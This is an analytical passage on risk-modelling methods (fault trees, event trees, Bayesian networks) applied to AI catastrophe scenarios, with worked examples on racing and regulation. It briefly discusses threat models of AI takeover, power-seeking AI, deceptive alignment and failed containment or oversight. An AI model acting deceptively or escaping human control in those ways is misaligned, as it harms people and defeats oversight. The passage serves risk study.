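Each decision node has a separate arrow to every bottom event it influences in that part of the tree, because the strength of the influence may differ between events. For example, Barrett and Baum suggest that review boards might be more effective against AI based partly on the human brain, which could require large dedicated projects, than against AI that emerges from existing computer networks. A single arrow to "seed AI is created" would not show this difference.

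The number of arrows grows quickly. The part of the model about making an AI's goals safe includes three kinds of attempt: those that rely on mathematical proof, those that train the AI during takeoff, and others. Each can fail in five ways: nobody makes the attempt, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, so there are 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 bottom events, and "Encourage Safety" has an arrow to each. To quantify this part, an analyst would need at least two probabilities for each event, one with encouragement and one without.

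ASI-PATH has no node for racing between developers. Barrett and Baum mention a race between projects as a possible reason to favour an early launch, and include a competing team among the adversaries who might interfere with an AI's goals. That interference is an event that would affect only some of the bottom events, whereas a race could also lead developers to skip attempts at safety or implement them badly. The companion chapter lists an arms race among the factors that may be important, but its fault tree does not include one. The arrows would work well for showing the effects of racing, but racing should be an uncertain variable instead of a decision, since no single developer or government chooses whether there is a race.

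### Gates with uncertain logic

In one part of ASI-PATH, Barrett and Baum could not say whether the safety measures were alternatives or were all needed, so they labelled two gates "AND/OR?". The upper gate joins the failure of measures built into the seed AI before launch with the failure of measures taken during takeoff. If it is an AND gate, the AI's goals are unsafe only when both sets of measures fail, so either set would be enough for safety. If it is an OR gate, one failure is enough to make the goals unsafe, so safety needs both sets.

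The lower gate joins the failures of four measures to be built in before launch: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training during takeoff, and anything else. Again, there are arguments on each side. An AI that is open to training might not need safe goals at the start, because people could adjust its goals later. But safe goals may be useless unless they are also stable.

The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can matter more than any of the probabilities. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the four measures independently has a 0.2 probability of failing. The probability that the built-in measures fail as a group is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 with an AND gate and 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59, with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum propose running the model with each combination of gates, of which there are four in this case, and perhaps giving each combination a probability. More recently,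 Jackson and colleagues still describe both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the values of the main parameters as contested.

An "AND/OR?" gate is the wrong way to represent a contributing condition such as racing, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. The gate expresses doubt about whether harm requires a race or a race guarantees harm, when neither is true. Averaging models based on these two rules may give a plausible number, but neither model describes the situation.

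### Putting numbers on the requirements

Barrett and Baum left ASI-PATH unquantified because they considered many of its parameters highly uncertain and thought rigorous estimates would need much more research. Later that year, in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) gave an illustrative calculation for the six top conditions. They multiplied the conditions' probabilities, setting three to 1: that takeoff is possible, that humans create a seed AI, and that nothing deters the AI. For the other three, they inferred values from the published arguments of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, two writers on superintelligence who disagree about the danger, and weighted those values by their own view of each argument.

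> Containment fails (0.51) × humans fail to make the goals safe (0.55) × the AI does not make its own goals safe (0.905) ≈ 0.25

Using only Bostrom's arguments gave 0.51, and using only Goertzel's gave 0.1. Baum and colleagues stress that they made these estimates with little effort and that the result is probably too high, since it is far from certain that anybody will create a seed AI. Setting a condition's probability to 1 has the same effect as turning on a house event, so the 0.25 is conditional on takeoff being possible, somebody building the seed AI and deterrence failing. It could easily be misquoted as the overall probability of catastrophe.

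Contributing conditions appear in this calculation only as reasons the numbers might vary. For example, the probability that humans fail to make the goals safe depends on how hard they try, which a race could plausibly affect. Baum and colleagues also find that confining an AI strictly may affect two of the six factors in opposite directions. It makes a containment failure less likely, but may leave the AI with less opportunity to learn human values. The fault tree does not link those two factors, so the analyst has to remember to change both.

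### Conditions in later models

Later models of AI catastrophe place standing conditions in different positions. Touzet and colleagues give an example of a bow-tie, a diagram with a fault tree on the left for the causes of a critical event and an event tree on the right for its consequences. Their critical event is humans losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. The causes are all developments in the AI itself, such as deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims. Limits on computing resources, a standing condition, appear as a barrier alongside red teaming and interpretability tools. An analyst could also treat regulation as a barrier, but would then have to explain why it is weak. Racing is one possible explanation, but it has no position of its own in the diagram.

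*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) is closer to ASI-PATH, because it expresses a fast catastrophe through misuse as a formula of conditions joined mostly by AND. One part is an OR, which is met if the necessary knowledge is either already accessible or quick to acquire. The system must also be able to rapidly gain control of something capable of causing the catastrophe. On one of the paper's three routes, the means of catastrophe already exists behind a narrow authorisation boundary. This background condition is a requirement of that route only, since on another route somebody has to engineer the means first.

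The formula is also a weaker claim than an inhibit gate. The paper presents it as sufficient but not necessary for the catastrophe, and notes that catastrophes might also happen by accident or more slowly. Other routes can only add to the probability of catastrophe, so the probability of the whole combination is a minimum. The 0.015 from the running example is therefore correct as a minimum for the probability of harm and wrong only as an estimate of the total.

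## Event trees: branching on the condition

An inhibit gate on racing leaves out the cases in which harm follows without a race. An event tree can include them because it can represent both states of the condition. The analyst places a conditioning branch, which splits the tree on the state of a background condition, before the events that the condition affects. Each later event then has one probability on the racing side of the tree and another on the non-racing side.

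> Racing (0.5) → defect (0.10) → testing misses it (0.6) → review fails (0.5) = 0.015
>
> No racing (0.5) → defect (0.10) → testing misses it (0.2) → review fails (0.1) = 0.001
>
> Harm = 0.015 + 0.001 = 0.016

A release cannot happen both during a race and outside one, so the two paths are mutually exclusive and the sum of their probabilities is exact. The minimal cut sets of the house-event tree overlapped, so adding their probabilities gave too high a total.

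The full tree also covers the releases that end well.

| End state | Racing | No racing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has no defect | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.900 |
| Testing finds the defect | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| Review stops the release | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| Harm | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.016 |

The review stops half of all defective systems during a race and nine in ten without one. A fault tree for harm does not represent the near misses, where the review stops a defective system, although a regulator might learn more from them than from the rare accidents.

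### What the branch adds

The event tree shows the order of events, so a reader can see that the 0.5 for review applies to a system that has a defect, was built during a race and has already passed its tests. In a fault tree, the analyst has to write these conditions into the event's label.

The two sides of the tree can also contain different events. Suppose a developer with no rival has time for a second round of tests, which misses half of the defects that got through the first. This adds a step to the non-racing path and lowers the path's probability from 0.001 to 0.0005. The racing path lacks that step but might have a different one, in which the developer hears of a rival's launch date and asks the reviewers to finish early. House events can also switch such steps on and off, but the reader then has to compare two settings of one diagram.

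Each path can also be read as a story. For example, there is a race, the system has a defect, hurried testers miss it, and reviewers with too little access let it through. People with no training in risk analysis can follow this and object to a particular step. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also values step-by-step accounts, because most descriptions of catastrophic AI risk are vague. In Chin's pathway for weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin lists other risk sources as well and does not aim to build a quantitative model. Such a pathway covers only the case in which harm happens. A conditioning branch adds the same story without the condition,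 so a reader can compare the two.

### Early, late or nowhere

A conditioning branch has to come before the first event that the condition affects, but it need not be at the start of the tree. In the running example, racing does not affect the defect, so the tree can split on the defect first. The tree then has seven paths instead of eight, because systems without a defect no longer need separate racing and non-racing paths.

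If the analyst puts the branch later, between testing and review, testing needs a single average miss probability of 0.4. The probability of racing must also rise from 0.5, because testing misses more defects during a race. Among defective systems that pass testing, the share built during a race is (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.75.

> 0.10 × 0.4 × [(0.75 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 0.1)] = 0.016

The total is still correct, but an analyst who keeps the original 0.5 for racing gets 0.012. The late branch also hides the effect of racing on testing.

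A tree without the branch can also give the right total, 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.016, where the second 0.4 is the average probability that review fails once testing has missed the defect. But the effect of racing is now hidden in the averages. The 0.4 for testing might be an average of 0.6 and 0.2, or it might be 0.4 with and without a race. The averages can also go out of date without anyone noticing. If the probability of racing rises to 0.9, the correct total is 0.0272, but the tree without the branch still gives 0.016.

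### How the paths multiply

Each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of paths. The running example has four end states for each combination of conditions, so it has 8 paths with racing alone, 16 with racing and weak regulation, 128 with five conditions and 4,096 with ten. House events produce the same combinations, but an event tree also needs the probability of each one. The analyst can't multiply the conditions' separate probabilities if, say, a race makes governments reluctant to regulate. With five conditions, the full tree needs 31 probabilities for the conditions and 96 for the three later events.

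Nuclear analysts had a similar problem with support systems such as electric power and cooling water. Losing power disables several of the safety systems that protect a reactor core, although it does not damage the core directly. One solution was to build a separate event tree for the support systems. Each of its paths ends in a support state, such as "one of two power supplies is working". The analysts group the paths that leave the safety systems with the same support, and calculate the main tree once for each group, with the support state as a boundary condition, like a house event. They then multiply each result by the probability of its support state and add the products to get the total.

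The same approach could work for AI. Suppose five background conditions matter only because they reduce the time and access that testers and reviewers have. The analyst could group the 32 combinations into three states: enough time for testing and review, enough for review only, and too little for either. The main tree would then have 12 paths instead of 128. But grouping is less exact here than in a reactor. A pump without power fails regardless of what cut the power, while a race and a shortage of funds might both shorten testing but weaken it to different degrees.

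An alternative is fault-tree linking, one of the quantitative methods in *Analysis techniques for dependability*, the European standard for event trees. The support systems stay in the fault trees, and software combines these trees for each path so that a shared power supply counts only once. Wakefield and Epstein, in *Quantification of Fault Tree Models for Initiating Events*, say that analysts commonly use fault trees for support systems with several redundant sets of equipment, but they found no accepted procedure for cases where the support system's failure starts the accident. Racing would be harder to link this way because the fault trees would need separate events for failures that occur when work is rushed.

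### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a well-known argument about AI risk that follows a single path through an event tree. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AI systems that are advanced (they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power), planning (they make plans) and strategically aware (they understand how power over people would help those plans). The table gives his probability for each premise, assuming that the earlier ones are true, with 2070 as the deadline.

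| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
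| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The result is about 5 per cent. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to above 10 per cent. He describes all the numbers as unstable, and found that the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent when he used low and high values for the premises. A reader who now considers the first premise certain can set its probability to 1 and get about 8 per cent, if the other figures stay the same.

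In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims and notes the change. That form suits a discussion of each claim in turn, but not a calculation like Carlsmith's.

Premise 2 is a background condition because incentives to build a system last and do no harm by themselves. The argument covers only the branch where these incentives exist, although Carlsmith notes that somebody might build such systems without them, for example out of scientific curiosity. He therefore treats the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit every premise.

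Competition is not a separate premise, but it affects at least three of the probabilities. Under premise 3, it may lead developers to deploy systems they know could be dangerous, while regulation and liability discourage them from doing so. Under premise 4, Carlsmith expects less responsible developers to go first and put pressure on others to follow. Premise 5 depends on whether society corrects the problem, and developers who pay for safer methods may be at a disadvantage while it tries to do so.

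An invented example shows what a branch on racing could reveal. In this example, the probability of a race is 0.5 once premises 1 and 2 are true, and premises 1, 2 and 6 are unchanged.

| | Carlsmith | Race (invented) | No race (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Premise 4 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Premise 5 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Product of all six | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.012 |

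The weighted average of the two branches equals Carlsmith's figure at every step. His 0.65 for premise 4 is closer to the race branch's 0.80 than to the other branch's 0.40 because a race is more likely once premise 3 is true. His published numbers are therefore compatible both with a race making catastrophe more than seven times as likely and with a race making no difference.

Carlsmith's appendix gives a shorter version of the argument, with three premises, that drops the premise about incentives and averages over that condition instead. Carlsmith lowers the probability for alignment difficulty from 0.40 to 0.35, explaining that dangerous systems are less likely to look attractive when incentives are weak. Taken literally, the two figures imply a probability of 0.15 without strong incentives, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35, but a reader could not work this out from the shorter version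 alone.

A full event tree would have more than one path to catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses two:

> P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

p₁ is the probability of transformative AI, and p₂ is the probability that it takes over. On the first path the AI is not well aligned, and on the second it is well aligned but not open to correction. Including the second path corrects one of the omissions that make the estimate from a single chain a lower bound. Racing has no branch here either, though it could affect several of the four probabilities.

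### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a period of a few thousand years. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and there are two ways for each to fail:

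- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Destruction requires all four to fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the probability that each one succeeds if those before it have failed, then multiply the probabilities of failure. They illustrate this with five imaginary assessors.

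| Assessor | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.216 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4788 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6561 |

The strong optimist considers each survival story nine times as likely as the pessimist does, and destruction only 1/6,561 as likely. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures because each story faces serious difficulties.

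Social conditions enter mainly at the cultural plateau. A ban is hard to achieve because people disagree about the danger, the commercial rewards are large, and AI development is a race in which a developer that stops cannot stop its rivals. The probability of a ban combines all three reasons. But a race could also weaken alignment and oversight, and failure to agree on a ban would suggest that a race is under way. An assessor has to remember this when estimating the last two stages. Adding a branch before the cultural plateau for whether there is a race would give each later stage one probability with a race and another without.

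The order of the stages is also a problem. Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents one of the more plausible routes to a ban, because a serious accident could convince people of the danger and give governments an occasion to agree. Such an accident would usually mean that alignment and oversight had already failed on a smaller scale, but the calculation puts both after the ban. The paper describes a case in which a safety technology saves a city, so nobody bans further research, and a later system destroys humanity. A chronological tree would need a branch for an early accident, followed by a higher probability of a ban if the accident happens.

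### Do long chains make the answer too low?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks Carlsmith's estimate is far too low, partly because it multiplies probabilities over several steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain choose probabilities near one half at every step, so the product of n steps is close to 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.5 per cent and three give 12.5 per cent, and Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between them. The moderate optimist in the survival stories paper fits this pattern exactly, with four steps at 0.5 giving 1 in 16, or 6.25 per cent.

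Splitting a step in two leaves the product unchanged if the second probability is properly conditional on the first. The product is biased downward when assessors don't raise their later probabilities enough after assuming that the earlier steps happened. Soares tried both versions of Carlsmith's argument and got 77 per cent with three premises but 69 per cent with six, which he took as a sign that he had made this mistake. These were one person's quick guesses, so they are weak evidence of a general bias. Carlsmith got about 5 per cent from both versions, but this is weak evidence against a general bias because he had deliberately made his numbers consistent.

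Carlsmith replies that some conclusions do require many things to go a certain way, and that a shorter argument can hide this. Being struck by lightning during a shark attack, just after winning the lottery, is improbable however few steps the argument has. If a condition makes several steps more likely together, he recommends making it a premise and also counting the cases in which it is false. A conditioning branch does both. Suppose that six steps each have an overall probability of 0.5. If they are independent, the chance of all six is 1 in 64. If a single condition decides them all, the chance is 0.5, which a tree that branches on that condition gives directly.

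The reply works only for shared causes that somebody has identified. Carlsmith suggests the speed of AI progress and the general competence of society's response as shared causes. He sees little real-world connection between how hard alignment is and how well society responds, so the best link he can suggest is that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, is right in general. An analyst could branch on that too, but the branch would represent trust in a person's judgement, and no policy could change it the way a policy might end a race.

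## Bayesian networks: making the condition a parent variable

An event tree that branches on racing must show testing and review twice, once on each side of the branch, while a Bayesian network shows each only once. Racing becomes a parent node with an arrow to each event whose probability it changes. The two sides of the branch become two rows in each such event's conditional probability table.

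### The running example as a network

In the running example, racing (R) has arrows to the failure of testing (M) and the failure of review (F), but not to the defect (D). Every variable must have a value for every release, even one without a defect, so M and F need slightly wider definitions. M now means that testing would miss a defect if the system had one, and F means that review would let a defective system through.

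| Variable | Parent | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| R: there is a race | none | 0.5 |
| D: the system has a defect | none | 0.10 |
| M: testing would miss a defect | R | 0.6 with a race, 0.2 without |
| F: review would let a defective system through | R | 0.5 with a race, 0.1 without |

As in the storm example, the joint probability is the product of each variable's probability given its parents.

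> P(R, D, M, F) = P(R) × P(D) × P(M | R) × P(F | R)

Four yes-or-no variables have 16 possible combinations, and the six numbers in the tables determine the probability of each. Harm (H) is a fifth variable, with D, M and F as its parents. Its table has eight rows, with a 1 where all three parents are true and a 0 elsewhere. Harm therefore occurs in two of the 16 combinations, one with a race (R) and one without, and adding their probabilities gives the overall probability of harm.

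> P(H) = (0.5 × 0.10 × 0.6 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.016

The event tree gave the same answer from the same six numbers. The network makes it easier to change an assumption, because each assumption about influence is an arrow that is either present or absent. For example, an analyst who thinks hurried engineers build in more defects can add an arrow from R to D and give D's table two rows, say 0.14 with a race and 0.06 without. The average for D is still 0.10, but the probability of harm rises to 0.0216 because more defects now occur in the releases with the weakest safeguards.

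### A condition with three levels

A node can have more than two states, so a network can also represent how intense a race is. Suppose half of all releases still take place during a race, but some races are moderate and others intense.

| Racing | Probability | Testing misses the defect | Review fails | Harm at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
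| Intense | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.049 |

Averaged over moderate and intense races, the two safeguards still fail with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. However, the overall probability of harm rises from 0.016 to 0.0168, because both safeguards are most likely to fail in the same releases. Intense races account for a fifth of releases but 58 per cent of the harm, which the yes-or-no version could not show.

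An event tree can also represent three levels, using a three-way branch. This is harder in a fault tree because every event either occurs or does not. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 1999) gives the example of an electrical component that can fail open or fail short. A fault tree needs a separate event for each kind of failure, plus a non-standard gate to prevent both from occurring at once, while a Bayesian network needs one node with three states.

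### A second condition that depends on the first

Weak regulation (W) can be a second parent of F. Suppose its probability is 0.5 whether or not there is a race. A developer with no rival usually acts on the reviewers' findings, so it matters little whether the reviewers have legal powers. A developer in a race is more likely to ignore the findings unless the law prevents it.

| | Review fails | Harm |
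|---|---|---|
| Race, weak regulation | 0.80 | 0.0480 |
| Race, strong regulation | 0.20 | 0.0120 |
| No race, weak regulation | 0.12 | 0.0024 |
| No race, strong regulation | 0.08 | 0.0016 |

These figures average to the original 0.5 with a race and 0.1 without one, so the overall probability of harm is still 0.016. But weak regulation now makes harm four times as likely during a race and only 1.5 times as likely otherwise, so no single figure for its effect would be correct in both states.

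The conditions may also influence each other. If a race makes governments reluctant to regulate, the analyst can add an arrow from R to W. If the probability of weak regulation is 0.7 during a race and 0.3 without one, the overall probability of harm rises to 0.0195, even though the table for F is unchanged.

Analysts can avoid writing out a full table by using a noisy-OR gate, which Portinale and Bobbio recommend for this kind of modelling. Each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect, and a "leak" probability covers causes the model does not list. The fault tree with ordinary and rushed misses already had this form, with the ordinary miss as the leak.

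This shortcut fails when conditions reinforce each other. A noisy-OR gate fitted to the three table rows with at most one condition present gives a probability of 0.23 for the row with both, far below the table's 0.80. An analyst who expects racing and weak regulation to reinforce each other has to estimate that row directly.

### Translating the other devices

Bobbio and Portinale (2001), in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees*, showed that any fault tree maps directly into a Bayesian network, and that standard calculations on the network give the usual fault tree results. Their 1999 paper sets out the steps. Applied to the house-event tree for the running example, with its ordinary and rushed failures, they are as follows:

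1. Make a root node, meaning a node without parents, for each input at the bottom of the tree: racing, the defect, the ordinary miss, the rushed miss, the ordinary failure of review and the rushed failure of review. Racing appears in two places in the tree but gets only one node.
2. Make a node for each of the five gates.
3. Draw an arrow to each gate from each of its inputs.
4. Give each root node its probability and each gate a table of zeros and ones. For an AND gate, the table has a 1 only in the row where all the inputs are true. For an OR gate, it has a 0 only in the row where they are all false.

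Racing needs a single node because entering it twice, as separate events, would allow testing to happen during a race and review to happen outside one. The resulting network has 11 nodes and gives 0.016 when racing has a probability of 0.5. The analyst can reduce it to five nodes by summing over the ordinary and rushed failures, which leaves R as the only parent of M and F. The smaller network is easier to read, but it no longer shows how a race defeats the safeguards.

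A house event becomes a root node with a fixed value. Setting P(R) to 1 gives 0.030 and setting it to 0 gives 0.002, as in the two fault tree runs. The same network gives the overall figure when P(R) is 0.5, so the analyst can publish all three results from one model.

An inhibit gate becomes an AND table. With the gate at the top of the tree, racing is a fourth parent of harm, and the table for H has a 1 in only one of its 16 rows. The result is 0.015, and the error comes from a single entry, the 0 in the row with a defect, two failed safeguards and no race, which makes harm impossible in that case. Changing this entry to 1 gives the correct 0.016. The arrow from R to H then has no effect, and the analyst can delete it. If an inhibit gate has a proportion in its ellipse, the AND table has that proportion in place of its 1.

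To convert an event tree, the analyst turns each split into a node and draws arrows to it from the earlier splits that change its probability. The conditioning branch on racing becomes a parent of M and F. The end states become one node with four states, again with a table of zeros and ones.

Event trees are harder to translate into networks when their branches contain different events. In the earlier tree, for example, only a developer with no rival had time for a second round of tests. A network has the same nodes in every case, so the node for the second round needs a third state, "not held", which has a probability of 1 during a race. The network also doesn't show the order of events, which was one of the main reasons event trees suited readers without training.

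Minimal cut sets are also much less useful. The only one in the five-node network is {defect, testing misses it, review fails}. It leaves out racing, which changes the probabilities of failures but isn't itself a failure. With other probability tables, a network may have no cut sets at all. In an example from Portinale and Bobbio, a control system has two power supplies and can borrow a third when other systems aren't using it. The spare is available 30 per cent of the time, so when the system loses both of its own supplies, it fails with probability 0.7 instead of 1, and those two failures aren't a cut set. Portinale and Bobbio conclude that cut sets no longer make sense in such a network. They propose ranking complete descriptions of the system by probability, where each description specifies whether every component is working or failed.

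### Hybrid models

A plant may already have hundreds of fault trees that its engineers understand, so there may be little reason to translate them all into Bayesian networks. Engineers have instead developed hybrids that keep the trees and add a network of human and organisational conditions underneath. *Hybrid Causal Logic Methodology for Risk Assessment*, from the University of Maryland, uses event trees or similar diagrams to describe accident sequences, fault trees to describe how the physical system contributes to them, and a Bayesian network to trace the causes back to their human and organisational origins. The network suits the last task because it does not require complete knowledge of how causes produce effects.

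*Risk_OMT* (Vatn, 2011) describes a choice between full and hybrid translation. Full translation uses a Bayesian network for both the soft influences between "risk influencing factors" and the formal logic of the trees. The hybrid uses a network only for the soft influences and processes the trees in the ordinary way.

Much of this work concerns industries where the condition of an organisation matters as much as its equipment. *On the use of the hybrid causal logic method* reviews the Maryland approach, first applied to aviation, for use in Norwegian offshore oil and gas. Risk analysts there had concentrated on planning installations and needed better ways to include human and organisational factors during operation. *Incorporating organizational factors* applies a hybrid to airline maintenance and adds system dynamics, which simulates how quantities change over time, to show how changing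 organisational factors affect risk.

For the running example, the hybrid would consist of a small network for racing and weak regulation and a fault tree in which harm requires D, M and F. The analyst solves the tree once for each combination of conditions, using the matching probabilities for M and F, and weights the results by the probabilities from the network. Passing only the average failure probabilities, 0.4 and 0.3, to the tree would be quicker but would give 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.012 instead of 0.016, because the averages leave out the tendency of both safeguards to be weak at the same time. The Maryland method avoids this error because, as the patent *System and methods for assessing risk using hybrid causal logic* explains, the network supplies a joint probability distribution for the events and conditions in the trees, not just a separate probability for each.

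Analysts of human error often use a simpler method than a network. They multiply a basic error rate by a factor for each adverse condition, such as time pressure or poor training. In the running example, racing would have a factor of 3 for testing (0.2 × 3 = 0.6) and 5 for review (0.1 × 5 = 0.5). Each condition needs only one factor per task, and a reader can see at once how strong the analyst thinks its effect is.

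The method works well for small error rates but can give impossible results for large ones. If inexperienced staff double the rate at which testing misses defects, the rate during a race becomes 0.2 × 3 × 2 = 1.2. Multiplying the odds instead keeps the result below 1. A miss rate of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2, so doubling them gives 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. Factors also can't represent conditions whose effects depend on each other. Review fails with probability 0.08 when regulation is strong and there is no race. Racing alone multiplies this by 2.5, and weak regulation alone multiplies it by 1.5. Multiplying by both factors gives 0.30, but the table for F has 0.80 for a race under weak regulation.

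### Networks in AI risk assessment

In work on AI, Bayesian networks have mostly been proposed for a later stage. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025), assessors trace pathways from features of an AI system, such as its capabilities, to harm in society. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little data for precise figures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports that Wisakanto and colleagues see networks as something analysts could add to these pathways to represent dependence and combine different kinds of evidence.

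Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to look for background conditions, which they call the "enabling conditions" of a pathway, as well as its direct triggers. But broad probability bands may hide the effect of such a condition. In the running example, the probability of harm is 0.016 overall and 0.030 during a race. Both lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so an assessor using orders of magnitude would give them the same rating.

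Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that fault trees may be inadequate because an AI system can fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram. A Bayesian network can represent more kinds of influence than a fault tree, but only between variables that somebody thought to include, so it does not solve this problem.

#### A phishing network without a final number

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, want to use Bayesian networks to decide when a model's cyber risk has become intolerable. They criticise AI developers' current thresholds for being yes-or-no tests of capability, often with vague qualifiers such as "meaningful" uplift. They propose breaking a threshold into variables, each with several states, and connecting these in a network. The final node would give probabilities for states such as low, medium, high and intolerable risk.

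The case study is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain information or access. The network's outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Its causes include "AI Linguistic Mastery" on the attacker's side and "Technical Email Filtering" on the defender's. Another node, the increase in phishing made possible by AI, has four states. It might depend on the availability of AI tools with offensive capabilities and on how well existing methods detect phishing.

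Jackson and colleagues collect numbers that could inform such nodes. In one experiment they cite, automated AI phishing had a click-through rate of 54 per cent, about the same as human experts and well above the 12 per cent for traditional attacks. They also report that observed phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. Neither result can be used directly as a row in a conditional probability table, because the experiment compares kinds of message, while the final node also needs figures for different levels of filtering, and the rise in attacks has many possible causes besides AI.

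The paper calls its phishing network illustrative and does not use it to calculate whether any model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. The case study therefore shows which variables a network might contain, but does not yet show that analysts can use the network to estimate the risk. Some of the variables represent background conditions, such as the state of defences and access to AI tools, but none of the named variables represents racing between developers or the strength of regulation.

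#### Nine cyberattack models with numbers

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the organization's scenario method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading state agencies, and represents each as a Bayesian network.

The root nodes are scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which test whether an AI system can complete hacking tasks. Each score is the hardest task the system can complete, and each of the other estimates depends on one of the two scores. AI capability is therefore a parent variable, like racing in the running example, and raises the probability of several steps of an attack at once. The analyst can fix a score, as with a house event, or give it a probability distribution when the system's capability is uncertain.

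Each step of the attack has two states, success and failure. An attacker must succeed at every step, so the probability of success for the whole attack is a product, where B is the relevant benchmark score:

> P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1, B) × P(step 3 | step 2, B) × …

Experts only have to estimate the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded, since a failure ends the attack. This keeps the number of estimates manageable, but Murray and colleagues note that the networks can't be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one step is given success at another. Two states also can't represent partial success. An intruder who gets in but leaves identifying traces counts as successful, although the traces may make later steps harder. Experts can allow for this only by adjusting the probabilities of those later steps.

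Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model playing five expert characters. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. No single quantity, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, was consistently the main reason for the increase.

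The two exceptions, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, show how sensitive the results are to the source of the estimates. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would hinder the attackers, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI. That alone can lower an average when the original range includes a few very large values. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

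These networks hold most background conditions fixed or leave them out. The type of target, for instance, determines the level of defence. The networks do not represent how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks, and the main analysis has no node for racing or regulation. The networks also treat attackers as having unrestricted access to the AI system's capabilities, whatever safeguards its developer has built in.

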